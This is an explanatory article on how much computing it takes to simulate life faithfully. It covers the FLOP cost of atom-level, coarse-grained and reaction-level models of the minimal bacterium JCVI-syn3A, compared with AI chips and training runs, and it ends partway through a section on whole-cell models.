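# How much computing it takes to simulate cells, organisms and ecosystems faithfully

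## What it means to simulate life faithfully, and how the cost is counted

Scientists simulate an organism, or a community of organisms, by describing it as a list of numbers and computing how those numbers change from one moment to the next. The numbers can stand for the positions of atoms, the amounts of each protein in a cell, the voltages of neurons, the angles of joints, or the counts of trees and deer. Most models cover one process in one part of an organism. A complete model would behave like a whole bacterium, mouse or forest.

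The computing needed to run a faithful copy of an organism varies by many powers of ten, depending on what it means for the copy to behave like the original and on how finely the model divides the organism. Such copies would be useful to biologists. The amount of computing also bears on a claim about advanced AI, that an AI with some reason to keep life would keep it in computers rather than on Earth. Nobody can assess that claim without estimating how much computing a faithful copy needs.

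### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model brains in software, distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches the living system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

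Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and it can be convincing on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, however, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because a diary holds far less information than the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

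The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying human brains into software, and they took it from computer science. A program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the way its processor changes them. It leaves out the voltages in the wires, which make no difference to the result. They also put the idea in mathematical form. Write *x* for the state of the living system, *I* for its inputs and *O* for its outputs. At each step a rule *f* produces the next state, and a rule *g* reads the output off the current state:

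*x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(t)),  *O*(t) = *g*(*x*(t))

The model has a state and two rules of its own, *F* and *G*. It is a simulation if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the real ones when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. A simulation is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. The diary model's outputs look right, but its *F* is unrelated to how a brain works.

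Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's faithfulness separately from its form, defining it as how well the model's predictions match measurements of the real system. A model of a mouse brain that includes every neuron but gives the synapses (the junctions between neurons) the wrong strengths has the right form for an emulation, but it could still predict the mouse's behaviour less accurately than a crude statistical fit.

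### Three standards of faithfulness

Suppose that someone builds a model of a particular forest. There are at least three things one could ask of it.

**The same history.** The model reproduces what happens to a particular forest event by event, such as a certain oak falling in a certain storm and a certain seedling filling the gap. This is the most natural meaning of "copy", but for many living systems it is possible only for a short time, because they are chaotic and tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model's history has nothing in common with the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, so a brain very plausibly fails their strict definition of a system that a computer can simulate. They suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the system. A mouse emulation that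 passed this test would have a future that the original mouse could have had, though not the same one.

**The same statistics.** The simulated forest loses the right number of oaks per decade, and its mix of ages and species looks like that of a real forest. This standard has a generic version and an individual one. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a brain emulation that shows the full range of its species' typical behaviour from an emulation of one particular brain, whose activity must resemble the original's more than any other brain's. They say that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation. The two versions may need equally powerful computers, but they need very different data, because a generic mouse can draw on measurements from thousands of mice, while a particular mouse requires a detailed scan of that animal.

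One standard of faithfulness is that a model **responds to an intervention as the real system would**. If the beetles are removed or rainfall is cut by a third, the model forest should change as the real one would. For a bacterium, the intervention might be deleting a gene, and for a mouse, giving a drug or silencing chosen neurons. A model can meet the statistical standard and fail this one, because many different mechanisms produce the same undisturbed behaviour and only some of them respond correctly when a part is removed. In brain research, Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings of neural activity often cannot determine a model's parameters, and they want tests of brain models to include controlled disturbances as well as predictions of ordinary activity.

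For most purposes, the right test of faithfulness seems to be whether a model responds to interventions as the real system would. This test rules out imitations like the diary model without requiring event-by-event prediction of a chaotic system. But the possible interventions are endless, and a model that gives the right answer for every single-gene deletion may still fail for a new antibiotic. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little until someone specifies which outputs and disturbances it covers.

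### Levels of detail

A modeller also has to choose what counts as one unit. Five levels cover most models of living things. The time steps in the table are rough conventional values, and individual models vary.

| Level | One unit | Typical time step | Steps per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | an atom | 2 millionths of a billionth of a second | 5 × 10^14 |
| Reacting molecules | a molecule, or the amount of one substance in a small volume | tens of microseconds | 10^4 to 10^5 |
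| Cells or neurons | a cell, or a piece of one | 0.1 to 1 millisecond | 10^3 to 10^4 |
| Bodies | a bone, a muscle or a patch of tissue | about 1 millisecond | about 10^3 |
| Populations | a group of similar organisms | a day to a month | less than 10^-4 |

Sandberg and Bostrom use a finer division for the brain alone, with eleven levels that run from abstract information processing at the top to quantum interactions between molecules at the bottom. From the fourth level down, nearly every level keeps what the one above it tracks and adds something. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire, level 5 adds the ion channels and voltages along each cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of small molecules inside each compartment of the cell. The computing required grows quickly at lower levels, but the theory gets easier, because physicists understand the mechanics of atoms much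 better than anyone understands what a brain region computes. Low-level models also need an enormous number of simple facts, such as which molecule sits where, while high-level models need a small number of facts that are very hard to get.

A modeller can safely stop at a coarse level when the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its small, fast parts affect its large, slow parts only through their averages. Digital computers are designed this way, so the exact currents in a chip don't affect the sum it computes. Lasers are a natural example, because a model of the light's overall pattern predicts it accurately without following each atom. Turbulent fluids are the standard counterexample, because small eddies keep feeding into large ones, and no model of the large eddies alone can predict how they behave.

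Where living things fall between the laser and the turbulent fluid is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small events can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This makes the history standard harder to meet, but it matters much less for the statistical standard, because ordinary noise of similar size would have the same effect in the living animal. In their informal poll of experts at a 2007 workshop, most put the detail necessary for a human brain at levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought higher-level models might be enough, and two thought the first working emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9, the arrangement and location of protein complexes. The poll was small and is now old, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details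 a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved.

### The cost formula

Once the level is fixed, a single formula gives the amount of arithmetic:

**cost = number of units × steps per simulated second × operations per unit per step × simulated seconds**

The result is a number of FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine does each second. FLOP relate to FLOP/s as kilometres relate to kilometres per hour. The numbers get so large that it is only practical to write them as powers of ten. 10^3 is a thousand, 10^9 is a billion, and adding three to the exponent multiplies the number by a thousand.

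As a toy case, take 1,000 simplified neurons with a step of a tenth of a millisecond, which makes 10^4 steps per simulated second. Assume 100 operations to update each neuron at each step, and run the model for one simulated minute:

10^3 × 10^4 × 10^2 × 60 = 6 × 10^10 FLOP

To run in real time, with each simulated second taking one second on the clock, the computer must run at 10^9 FLOP/s. A machine a tenth as fast would take ten minutes to simulate one minute, but it would do the same 6 × 10^10 operations.

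If we replace the 1,000 neurons with 1,000 atoms and change only the time step, each simulated second takes 5 × 10^14 steps. The simulated minute then takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 50 billion times more, entirely because the step is shorter. A real neuron also contains many trillions of atoms, so moving from neurons to atoms increases both the number of steps and the number of units.

The number of operations per unit is the least certain term. It depends on how many neighbours each unit interacts with, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses can need far more arithmetic than one with ten. The formula also leaves out two things that can matter more than arithmetic.

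Simulations also need memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain built from fairly simple neurons in real time would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern chip can do the arithmetic, but it takes several to hold the model, and those chips have to exchange signals constantly. They conclude that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating brains of mammalian size, ahead of raw speed.

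The other is order, because each step needs the result of the one before. The toy simulation of one minute of atomic motion has 3 × 10^16 steps. At one microsecond per step, it would take about 950 years, and more computers would shorten that only if they made each step faster.

### Chips and training runs in 2026

A FLOP count means little without something to compare it with. One useful yardstick is a leading AI chip, the Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA now has in full production. Its speed depends heavily on how many bits the chip uses to store each number:

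| Precision | Peak speed of one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |

The speed falls about 530-fold from top to bottom. AI training can use low-precision numbers, and companies increasingly do it in 8 bits. Simulations of physical systems mostly use 32 or 64 bits, because rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. The advertised speed of an AI chip is therefore the wrong figure for most simulations of living things, and 10^14 FLOP/s per chip is a fairer round number.

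All of these are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Chips actually spend much of their time waiting for data. One estimate for AI training, in *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak. At that rate, 200,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, with a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, compared with 3.2 × 10^27 at full peak. Simulations can run at a much smaller fraction of the peak. One Rubin chip at its 32-bit peak would do the arithmetic for the toy minute of neurons in half a millisecond. But that minute has 600,000 steps that must run in sequence, and at a microsecond each they take 0.6 seconds, more than a thousand times longer.

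The other yardstick is a large AI training run, which shows roughly how much arithmetic a company will pay for in one project. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took much less. So 10^27 is the top of the range for large training runs.

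A total of 10^27 FLOP is enough to simulate about 32 years if each simulated second takes 10^18 FLOP, but only one second if it takes 10^27. Running such a simulation would take longer than training an AI model with the same number of operations, because simulation generally needs higher-precision arithmetic, which chips perform more slowly. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. At its peak 8-bit rate, this site would finish 10^27 operations in about 17 days. The same number would take about six years in 32-bit arithmetic and about 24 years in 64-bit.

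The largest AI training runs, used here as a yardstick, are also growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and training, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a simulation that needs a thousand times as much computing as today's largest training run would come within reach in a little over four years, and one that needs a billion times as much in about thirteen. Several atom-level models would need far more than that, and it is not clear that there would be enough chips, electricity or money to sustain fivefold growth for so long.

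## Following every atom in a cell

Atoms are the smallest units that biologists routinely simulate. The method, molecular dynamics, treats each atom as a point with a mass, calculates the force on it, moves it a tiny distance, and repeats. Welch, Laughton and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications*, describe typical simulations as hundreds of nanometres (billionths of a metre) across and covering nanoseconds to microseconds (billionths to millionths of a second) of simulated time. The smallest bacteria are about that wide, but even a fast-growing bacterium takes many minutes to divide, far longer than these simulations cover.

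### One step of molecular dynamics

A simulation needs a starting position for every atom. For a single protein, a researcher takes the structure from an experiment or a prediction program such as AlphaFold, places it in a box and fills the rest of the box with water and salt. Most of the atoms therefore belong to water molecules. In the smallest of Welch and colleagues' test systems, only 642 of about 21,000 atoms belong to the protein.

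The researcher then chooses a force field, which is a set of formulas and constants that gives the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. In its usual form it is a sum:

energy = Σ *k*(*r* − *r*₀)² + Σ *k*′(*θ* − *θ*₀)² + torsion terms + Σ (van der Waals energy + *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ/*r*)

The first term treats each chemical bond as a spring with a natural length *r*₀. The second does the same for the angle between neighbouring bonds, and the torsion terms cover twisting around a bond. The last sum covers pairs of atoms with no bond between them and combines the van der Waals force, a weak attraction that turns into strong repulsion when atoms touch, with the electric force between their charges *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ (constants of proportionality omitted). The force on an atom is the rate at which this energy falls as the atom moves.

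The bonded terms take little computation, because an atom has only a few bonds. Most of the computation goes into the forces between pairs of non-bonded atoms. Van der Waals forces fade so quickly that programs ignore them beyond a cutoff of about a nanometre, but water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so each atom still has some 400 neighbours within that distance. Searching for them at every step would be slow, so the program keeps a list of each atom's neighbours that reaches slightly past the cutoff, and rebuilds it only occasionally. In a simulation of water on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, described in *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025), the cutoff was 0.6 nanometres, the margin beyond it was 0.2 nanometres, and the program rebuilt the lists every 50 steps.

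Electric forces need different treatment. They fall with the square of the distance, but the number of atoms at a given distance grows with its square, so remote atoms matter collectively. Adding up every pair directly would take about 2 × 10^19 calculations per step for a system of 6 billion atoms. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics Simulations using Fast Ewald Summation with Prolates*, describe the standard way round this, which splits the 1/*r* in the electric energy into two parts:

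1/*r* = erfc(*r*/*λ*)/*r* + erf(*r*/*λ*)/*r*

The function erfc falls from 1 to nearly 0 within a few multiples of the chosen length *λ*, and erf is 1 minus erfc. The first part is short-range, so the program can compute it with the neighbour list. The second part is smooth, so the program can spread the charges onto a regular grid and solve for the whole grid at once with the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that breaks a pattern into waves. For *N* atoms the work grows as *N* log *N*, only slightly faster than the number of atoms. But every part of the grid affects every other part, so all the processors have to exchange data at every step.

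Finally, the program moves the atoms according to Newton's second law. If an atom has mass *m*, velocity *v* and position *x*, a force *F* acting for a short time Δ*t* gives

*v*(new) = *v* + (*F*/*m*)Δ*t*,  *x*(new) = *x* + *v*(new)Δ*t*

The time step Δ*t* is usually 2 femtoseconds, or 2 millionths of a billionth of a second. It can't be much longer, because bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds, and a simulation with only a few steps per vibration quickly becomes unstable. Even at 2 femtoseconds, programs usually hold those bonds at a fixed length. Simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps.

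### Why more processors do not buy more simulated time

Doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the arithmetic, but twice as many processors can do it in about the same time because each handles its own region of the simulation box. Adding processors helps less with simulating a longer period, because the steps have to run in order. Splitting the same box among more processors makes each step faster only up to a point, beyond which the processors spend most of their time waiting for each other's data.

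*LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of this limit on the world's largest supercomputers, using the popular simulation program LAMMPS. With enough processors, simulations using two standard force fields reached about 1,000 steps per second, whatever the size of the system. At 2 femtoseconds a step, that is about 170 nanoseconds of simulated time per day, so simulating a millisecond would take 16 years. Liang and colleagues reached a similar speed, 195 nanoseconds per day, for a million atoms with full electrostatics on 960 processor cores. That speed includes a 2.5-fold gain from their improved way of splitting the electric force.

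Welch and colleagues found that spreading a run over many processors can also triple the energy used per simulated nanosecond, even for large systems, and they recommend running many small jobs instead of one big one. That works well for a fast process that a researcher wants to watch many times, but much less well for a cell's life, because the cell has to grow before it can divide.

### The arithmetic for a whole cell

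In the blog post *all atom virtual cell*, the chemical engineer Andrew White estimated the computing needed to simulate a cell atom by atom. From benchmarks of existing programs, he takes about 5 × 10^4 FLOP to move one atom through one time step. This is plausible, because each atom has 400 neighbours and each pair is shared between two atoms, which leaves about 200 pairs per atom. At around 100 operations per pair, that comes to 2 × 10^4 FLOP, not counting work on the grid.

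White's smaller example is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with 493 genes that researchers made by stripping down the genome of a natural one. It is the standard test case for simulating a complete cell, because it is only 400 nanometres wide and biologists know most of its contents. With the surrounding water, a model of it has about 6 billion atoms. A millisecond has 5 × 10^11 steps of 2 femtoseconds, so

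6 × 10^9 atoms × 5 × 10^11 steps × 5 × 10^4 FLOP = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 15% of the arithmetic in the largest AI training runs. White's larger example, simulating a human cell of 10^14 atoms for 24 hours, needs about 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

The same method gives the computing needed to simulate one full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, which takes 105 minutes. Tracking every atom for that long takes 3.2 × 10^18 steps, or about 10^33 FLOP in total. This is a slight underestimate, because it holds the number of atoms fixed while a real cell grows. A coarser model of the same bacterium, which doesn't track atoms, can already simulate 105 minutes in six days of computing, as the University of Illinois reported in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

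| Simulation | FLOP | Compared with the largest AI training runs | Time at 1,000 steps per second | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3A for 1 millisecond | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 times | 16 years | 6 days |
| JCVI-syn3A for 105 minutes | 10^33 | a million times | 100 million years | 100,000 years |
| Human cell for 24 hours | 2 × 10^38 | 200 billion times | 1.4 billion years | 1.4 million years |

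The last two columns depend only on the number of steps and assume enough processors to reach the stated speed. They look like a much bigger obstacle than the FLOP column. If the computing in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 10^33 FLOP in about nine years and 2 × 10^38 in about sixteen. There is no similar trend in steps per second that would shorten 100,000 years to a time a laboratory could wait.

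White also fitted a trend to the simulations described in some 650 papers and extended it to forecast an all-atom virtual cell in 2074. The trend reflects how long researchers were willing to wait as well as how much arithmetic their computers could do, so it is a better guide than a FLOP count. But it doesn't account for physical limits. To simulate one cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A in a year, a computer would have to complete 10^11 steps per second. Light travels 3 millimetres in the time available for each step, so no signal could cross even one large chip, let alone the thousands of chips needed for 6 billion atoms. The 2074 date therefore seems too early for a complete life cycle unless somebody finds a way to take much longer steps or to skip most of them with a learned model.

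### The fastest machines and the largest systems

Two kinds of hardware have far exceeded 1,000 steps per second. The private laboratory D. E. Shaw Research builds a series of supercomputers, called Anton, that run only molecular dynamics. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes the chip in the latest one. The chip has hundreds of circuits that compute the force between pairs of atoms and other circuits for bonds, and the network connecting the chips is designed for the messages that a simulation needs to send. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that a machine with 512 of these chips simulates 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion per day, more than 100 times faster than any other computer available at the time. With 2-femtosecond steps, that would be about 580,000 steps per second.

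A single Anton 3 chip holds up to 110,000 atoms, so the whole machine can hold about 56 million, less than 1% of the atoms in JCVI-syn3A. Academic biologists can apply to use an Anton 3 at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. The centre's call for proposals, *NOW OPEN* (Madrid, 2025), advertises microseconds of simulated time per day for systems of several million atoms.

The other approach uses a Cerebras processor made from an entire silicon wafer, the size of a dinner plate, with hundreds of thousands of cores, so that each core can simulate a single atom. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*, the processor simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms at more than 699,000 steps per second, 457 times faster than the supercomputer Frontier. *Breaking the mold* (2024) reports up to 1.144 million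 steps per second for 200,000 atoms. Both results are for metals, using a force field in which atoms interact only with near neighbours. Water, proteins and DNA carry charges that act over long distances, so simulating a cell would require much more communication between cores at each step. The million-steps-per-second column in the table is therefore optimistic for a cell.

Simulations of biological material tend to cover either many atoms or long times. Researchers have simulated whole viruses and parts of cells with hundreds of millions of atoms, but only for short times. In one timing test, Liang and colleagues followed 106 million atoms of water for 2,000 steps, or a few trillionths of a second. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026), a review of work on the crowded interior of cells, lists all-atom runs of up to 35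 microseconds, but these simulated only 10 to 14 large molecules, whereas a JCVI-syn3A cell has more than 60,000 proteins.

A simulation can run out of memory before speed becomes a problem. Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, built an all-atom model of a coronavirus inside a droplet of lung fluid, with about a billion atoms. They could move the atoms into a stable arrangement, but they couldn't run the simulation because GROMACS, the program they used, needed too much memory for the grid it uses to calculate long-range electric forces.

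### A minimal cell made of beads

Coarse-graining reduces the computing needed by replacing several atoms with one larger unit, called a bead, that has their averaged behaviour. In Martini, a popular coarse-grained force field, a bead usually stands for four heavy atoms and the hydrogens attached to them, or for four water molecules. A simulation runs about a thousand times faster this way because it has fewer units and the forces between them vary more smoothly, which allows longer time steps.

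Stevens and colleagues used Martini to build the first molecular dynamics model of a complete cell, described in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023). They started from microscope images of JCVI-syn3A, which gave the positions of its 503 ribosomes, which make proteins. They threaded the chromosome between the ribosomes, added 60,887 soluble proteins based on measured amounts, and enclosed everything in a membrane of 1.3 million lipids. Most of the protein shapes came from AlphaFold. The model has 561 million beads, which represent more than 6 billion atoms. About 80% of the beads are water, and more than half of that water is outside the cell.

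When they tried to run it, GROMACS could not handle a system that large. BioExcel, a European centre that develops simulation software, has since described three problems. The program could number only about 179 million particles. Reading their positions for a single moment of the simulation could take 20 minutes. The 32-bit numbers that normally store positions were too coarse to give accurate distances between neighbouring beads in such a large box. BioExcel's programmers raised the limit to 1.4 billion particles, made reading and writing ten times faster and switched to 64-bit numbers for the largest runs.

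These changes made it possible to simulate a scaled-down JCVI-syn3A for 100 nanoseconds. Westendorp and colleagues also simulated a version half the normal width, with 87 million beads, and a model of a mitochondrion (the part of an animal cell that supplies most of its energy), with 985 million beads. They ran each of these two for one nanosecond, mainly to check that it didn't fall apart.

If the model cell has slightly too much water inside, or too many lipids on one side of the membrane, the pressure can deform or burst it, and this may only show up late in a run. The 2023 model also left out loose RNA and included only about 55% of the small molecules by number, and 66 of its 452 proteins had no known location.

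Stevens and colleagues expect dedicated computers to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future. They accept that the results would still depend on the cell's starting arrangement, because its contents would not have time to mix. Kearney and Flegg (2025), in *Particle-based simulation of non-elementary bimolecular kinetics*, point out that even this would be orders of magnitude too short for all but the fastest biological processes. A run of 100 microseconds covers about one 60-millionth of the cell's life cycle. If Martini reduces the computation a thousandfold, a full cycle still needs about 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times more than the largest AI training runs.

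Coarse-graining also loses accuracy. Proteins in Martini can't change their local folding, such as the coiling of a stretch of the chain. Cikhart, Leskourová and Kolář (2025) found in *Computer simulations of the bacterial ribosome* that a Martini ribosome was smaller and less flexible than one in all-atom simulations, although adjusting the model's settings helped. Mathur and colleagues also doubt whether coarse-grained models get the timing of events right. Smoothing the forces lowers the energy barriers that slow molecules down, so a simulated microsecond in Martini may not correspond to a real one.

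### Chemistry is missing

Even if someone had the 10^33 FLOP to simulate every atom of JCVI-syn3A for 105 minutes, the simulated cell would not grow or divide. In a standard force field, each bond is a spring whose energy keeps rising as it stretches, so bonds can never break and new ones can never form. The cell could not digest food, copy its DNA or join amino acids into a protein. Its molecules would only jostle, stick together and change shape. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model and suggest coupling it to a separate model of the cell's reactions.

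This weakens White's figures as estimates of the computing needed to simulate a cell faithfully. They cover only the atoms' motion, and a simulation that included chemistry would require more.

The addition that needs the least computing is a reactive force field, which recalculates the bonds at each step from the distances between atoms. The best known is ReaxFF. In the *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* tests, no supercomputer ran ReaxFF at more than 100 steps per second, whatever the size of the system. That is a tenth of the speed of the other two force fields.

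A more fundamental approach is to calculate the behavior of the electrons, which form the bonds between atoms. *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021) describes a method that completed one step for more than 100 million atoms in just under an hour. On a similar problem, the protein shell of HIV, the core of the calculation ran at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the computer sustained that speed for the whole hour, the step took roughly 10^13 FLOP per atom, about 200 million times White's figure. One life cycle of JCVI-syn3A would then need about 10^41 FLOP. This estimate is probably too high, since computers rarely sustain their best speed, but a tenfold error would make little difference to the conclusion.

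Quantum calculations are scaling to larger systems. According to insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024), a team used the Frontier supercomputer to simulate the motion of more than 2 million electrons, or roughly half a million atoms of organic material, at over 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 100 million atoms with density functional theory, the most common quantum method for molecules. The computation their version needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms, whereas in the textbook version it grows with the cube of that number.

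### Learned force fields

Machine-learned force fields are meant to give most of the accuracy of quantum calculations with much less computing. Researchers run quantum calculations on many small groups of atoms, then train a model to predict the energy and forces from the atoms' positions. The simulation still runs step by step, but the model replaces the usual formulas. If the training examples include bonds that break and form, the model can also learn to predict chemical reactions.

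Microsoft's *From static prediction to dynamic characterization* describes AI2BMD, a system that simulates proteins of more than 10,000 atoms with close to quantum accuracy and runs several orders of magnitude faster than density functional theory. *Scaling Biomolecular Simulations with Equivariant Models* scaled up to a complete HIV shell in water, 44 million atoms in all, but its stable simulations lasted only nanoseconds.

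Learned force fields still take more computation than ordinary ones. The water simulation on Fugaku used a network with three layers of 240 units each. Passing one atom's data between those layers takes over 2 × 10^5 operations, already four times White's figure for the entire step. The simulation advanced 51 nanoseconds per day in steps of 1 femtosecond, or about 590 steps per second.

Smaller learned models are faster. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports a median of 109 million atom-steps per second (one atom-step advances one atom by one time step) on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The card's peak speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so each atom-step uses up to a million FLOP of its capacity, twenty times White's figure. Simulating a millisecond of JCVI-syn3A takes 3 × 10^21 atom-steps. If the same speed held for a cell, 40,000 of these cards would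 need about 22 years.

A learned force field might therefore add chemistry using roughly ten to a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary one, instead of 200 million times as much. Simulating a life cycle of JCVI-syn3A would then take 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. These figures are guesses, because no one has yet trained a force field that covers all the reactions in a cell.

### Why more computing does not repair a force field

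A simulation can be wrong because it was too short or its steps were too coarse, and more computing fixes both. It can also be wrong because the force field gives the wrong energies, in which case a longer run makes the result more precise but no more accurate.

Small errors in energy matter a lot. Suppose that a protein switches between an open shape and a closed one. At equilibrium, the ratio of time spent in the two shapes is

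open : closed = e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is the difference in (free) energy between them and *kT* is a measure of the energy of random motion at temperature *T*. At body temperature, an error in Δ*E* of about a quarter of the strength of a hydrogen bond between two water molecules changes the ratio tenfold. A large protein has hundreds of such weak bonds, and the balance between its shapes depends on a small difference between large totals.

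Simulations of cell interiors already have this problem. Mathur and colleagues describe a model of human cytoplasm, the crowded fluid inside a cell, in which three enzymes from the same sugar pathway briefly clustered. Which enzymes touched each other depended on the force field. Welch and colleagues also warn that researchers can't swap one simulation program for another without changing the results. Until experiments show which force field is more accurate, running a simulation longer can't establish how the enzymes really cluster.

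Learned force fields have this problem too, because they inherit the errors of the quantum method that produced their training data, and they add errors of their own for arrangements of atoms that the data didn't cover. More computing can help indirectly, by allowing better quantum calculations and longer test runs to compare with experiments. But researchers have to do that computing to improve the force field before they simulate the cell, and White's figures don't include it.

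## Following molecules and reactions through a cell's life

Biologists can avoid most of this computing by following molecules instead of atoms. A whole-cell model covers all the known gene functions and reactions of a cell, usually without individual atoms. For each kind of protein, it stores how many copies the cell has, and sometimes roughly where each copy is. A chemical reaction changes these counts. The modeller takes the rate of each reaction from experiments instead of deriving it from the forces between atoms. The simulated cell can therefore grow and divide, which a standard force field doesn't allow.

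The most detailed model so far simulates the complete cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). It combines four methods because a technique that suits thousands of sugar molecules doesn't suit a single chromosome.

### Four methods in one cell

For the small molecules of metabolism, such as sugars and the building blocks of DNA, the model uses differential equations. Each equation adds up the reactions that make a substance and subtracts the reactions that use it. A common formula for one reaction is

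rate = *k* × *E* × [*S*] / (*K* + [*S*])

where *E* is the number of copies of the enzyme and [*S*] is the concentration of the substance it works on. One enzyme can carry out at most *k* reactions per second, and it works at half that speed when the concentration is *K*. An earlier model of the same bacterium, in Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, gives an idea of the numbers. A newborn cell takes up about 15,000 glucose molecules per second and can make up to 45,000 molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, from them. With so many molecules, random differences average out and a smooth equation works well.

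Gene expression is different. The 2022 model starts with about 200 messenger RNAs (mRNAs), the working copies of genes from which ribosomes build proteins, for 452 protein-coding genes. Most genes therefore have one mRNA or none at any moment, and an equation that gave a gene 0.4 of an mRNA would describe no actual cell. So the program draws random events instead. Each possible reaction has a propensity, which is how often it would happen per minute, on average, with the current numbers of molecules. If the propensities add up to *A*, the program sets the waiting time until the next event to

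*t* = −ln(*u*)/*A*

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. It then picks a reaction at random, in proportion to the propensities, updates the counts and draws again. Suppose that a gene produces an mRNA every 10 minutes on average, and that an mRNA lasts 2 minutes on average. While the cell has one such mRNA, the propensities are 0.1 and 0.5 per minute. The next event comes after 100 seconds on average, and five times out of six it is the destruction of the mRNA. Two runs from the same starting state have different histories, as two real sister cells would.

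This procedure treats the cell as a well-stirred liquid, in which any molecule can meet any other. To give molecules positions, the 2026 model divides the cell into cubes 10 nanometres wide, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. At each step a molecule can hop to a neighbouring cube, and two molecules can react only if they are in the same cube. Smaller cubes require shorter time steps, according to *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms*, which describes an earlier version with 8-nanometre cubes. A molecule with diffusion rate *D* takes roughly *l*²/6*D* to cross a cube of width *l*, or about 17 microseconds for a large protein that diffuses at one square micrometre per second in the 10-nanometre cubes. Halving the width of the cubes would require eight times as many cubes and four times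 as many steps.

The chromosome needs a fourth method because it is one long, connected object. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, describe it as a chain of 54,338 beads, each standing for 10 base pairs (the letters of the DNA code). Springs join neighbouring beads, the chain resists bending, and beads repel each other when they touch. The beads follow Brownian dynamics, which suits objects so small that the surrounding water stops them almost as soon as a push ends:

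*γ* × velocity = force from the other beads + random kicks

Here *γ* is the drag of the water. With drag and random kicks in place of water molecules, the time step can be 25 nanoseconds, about 12 million times longer than in an atom-level simulation. Cells also have enzymes that cut a strand of DNA, pass another through the gap and reseal the cut strand. The program models these enzymes by briefly letting the beads pass through one another.

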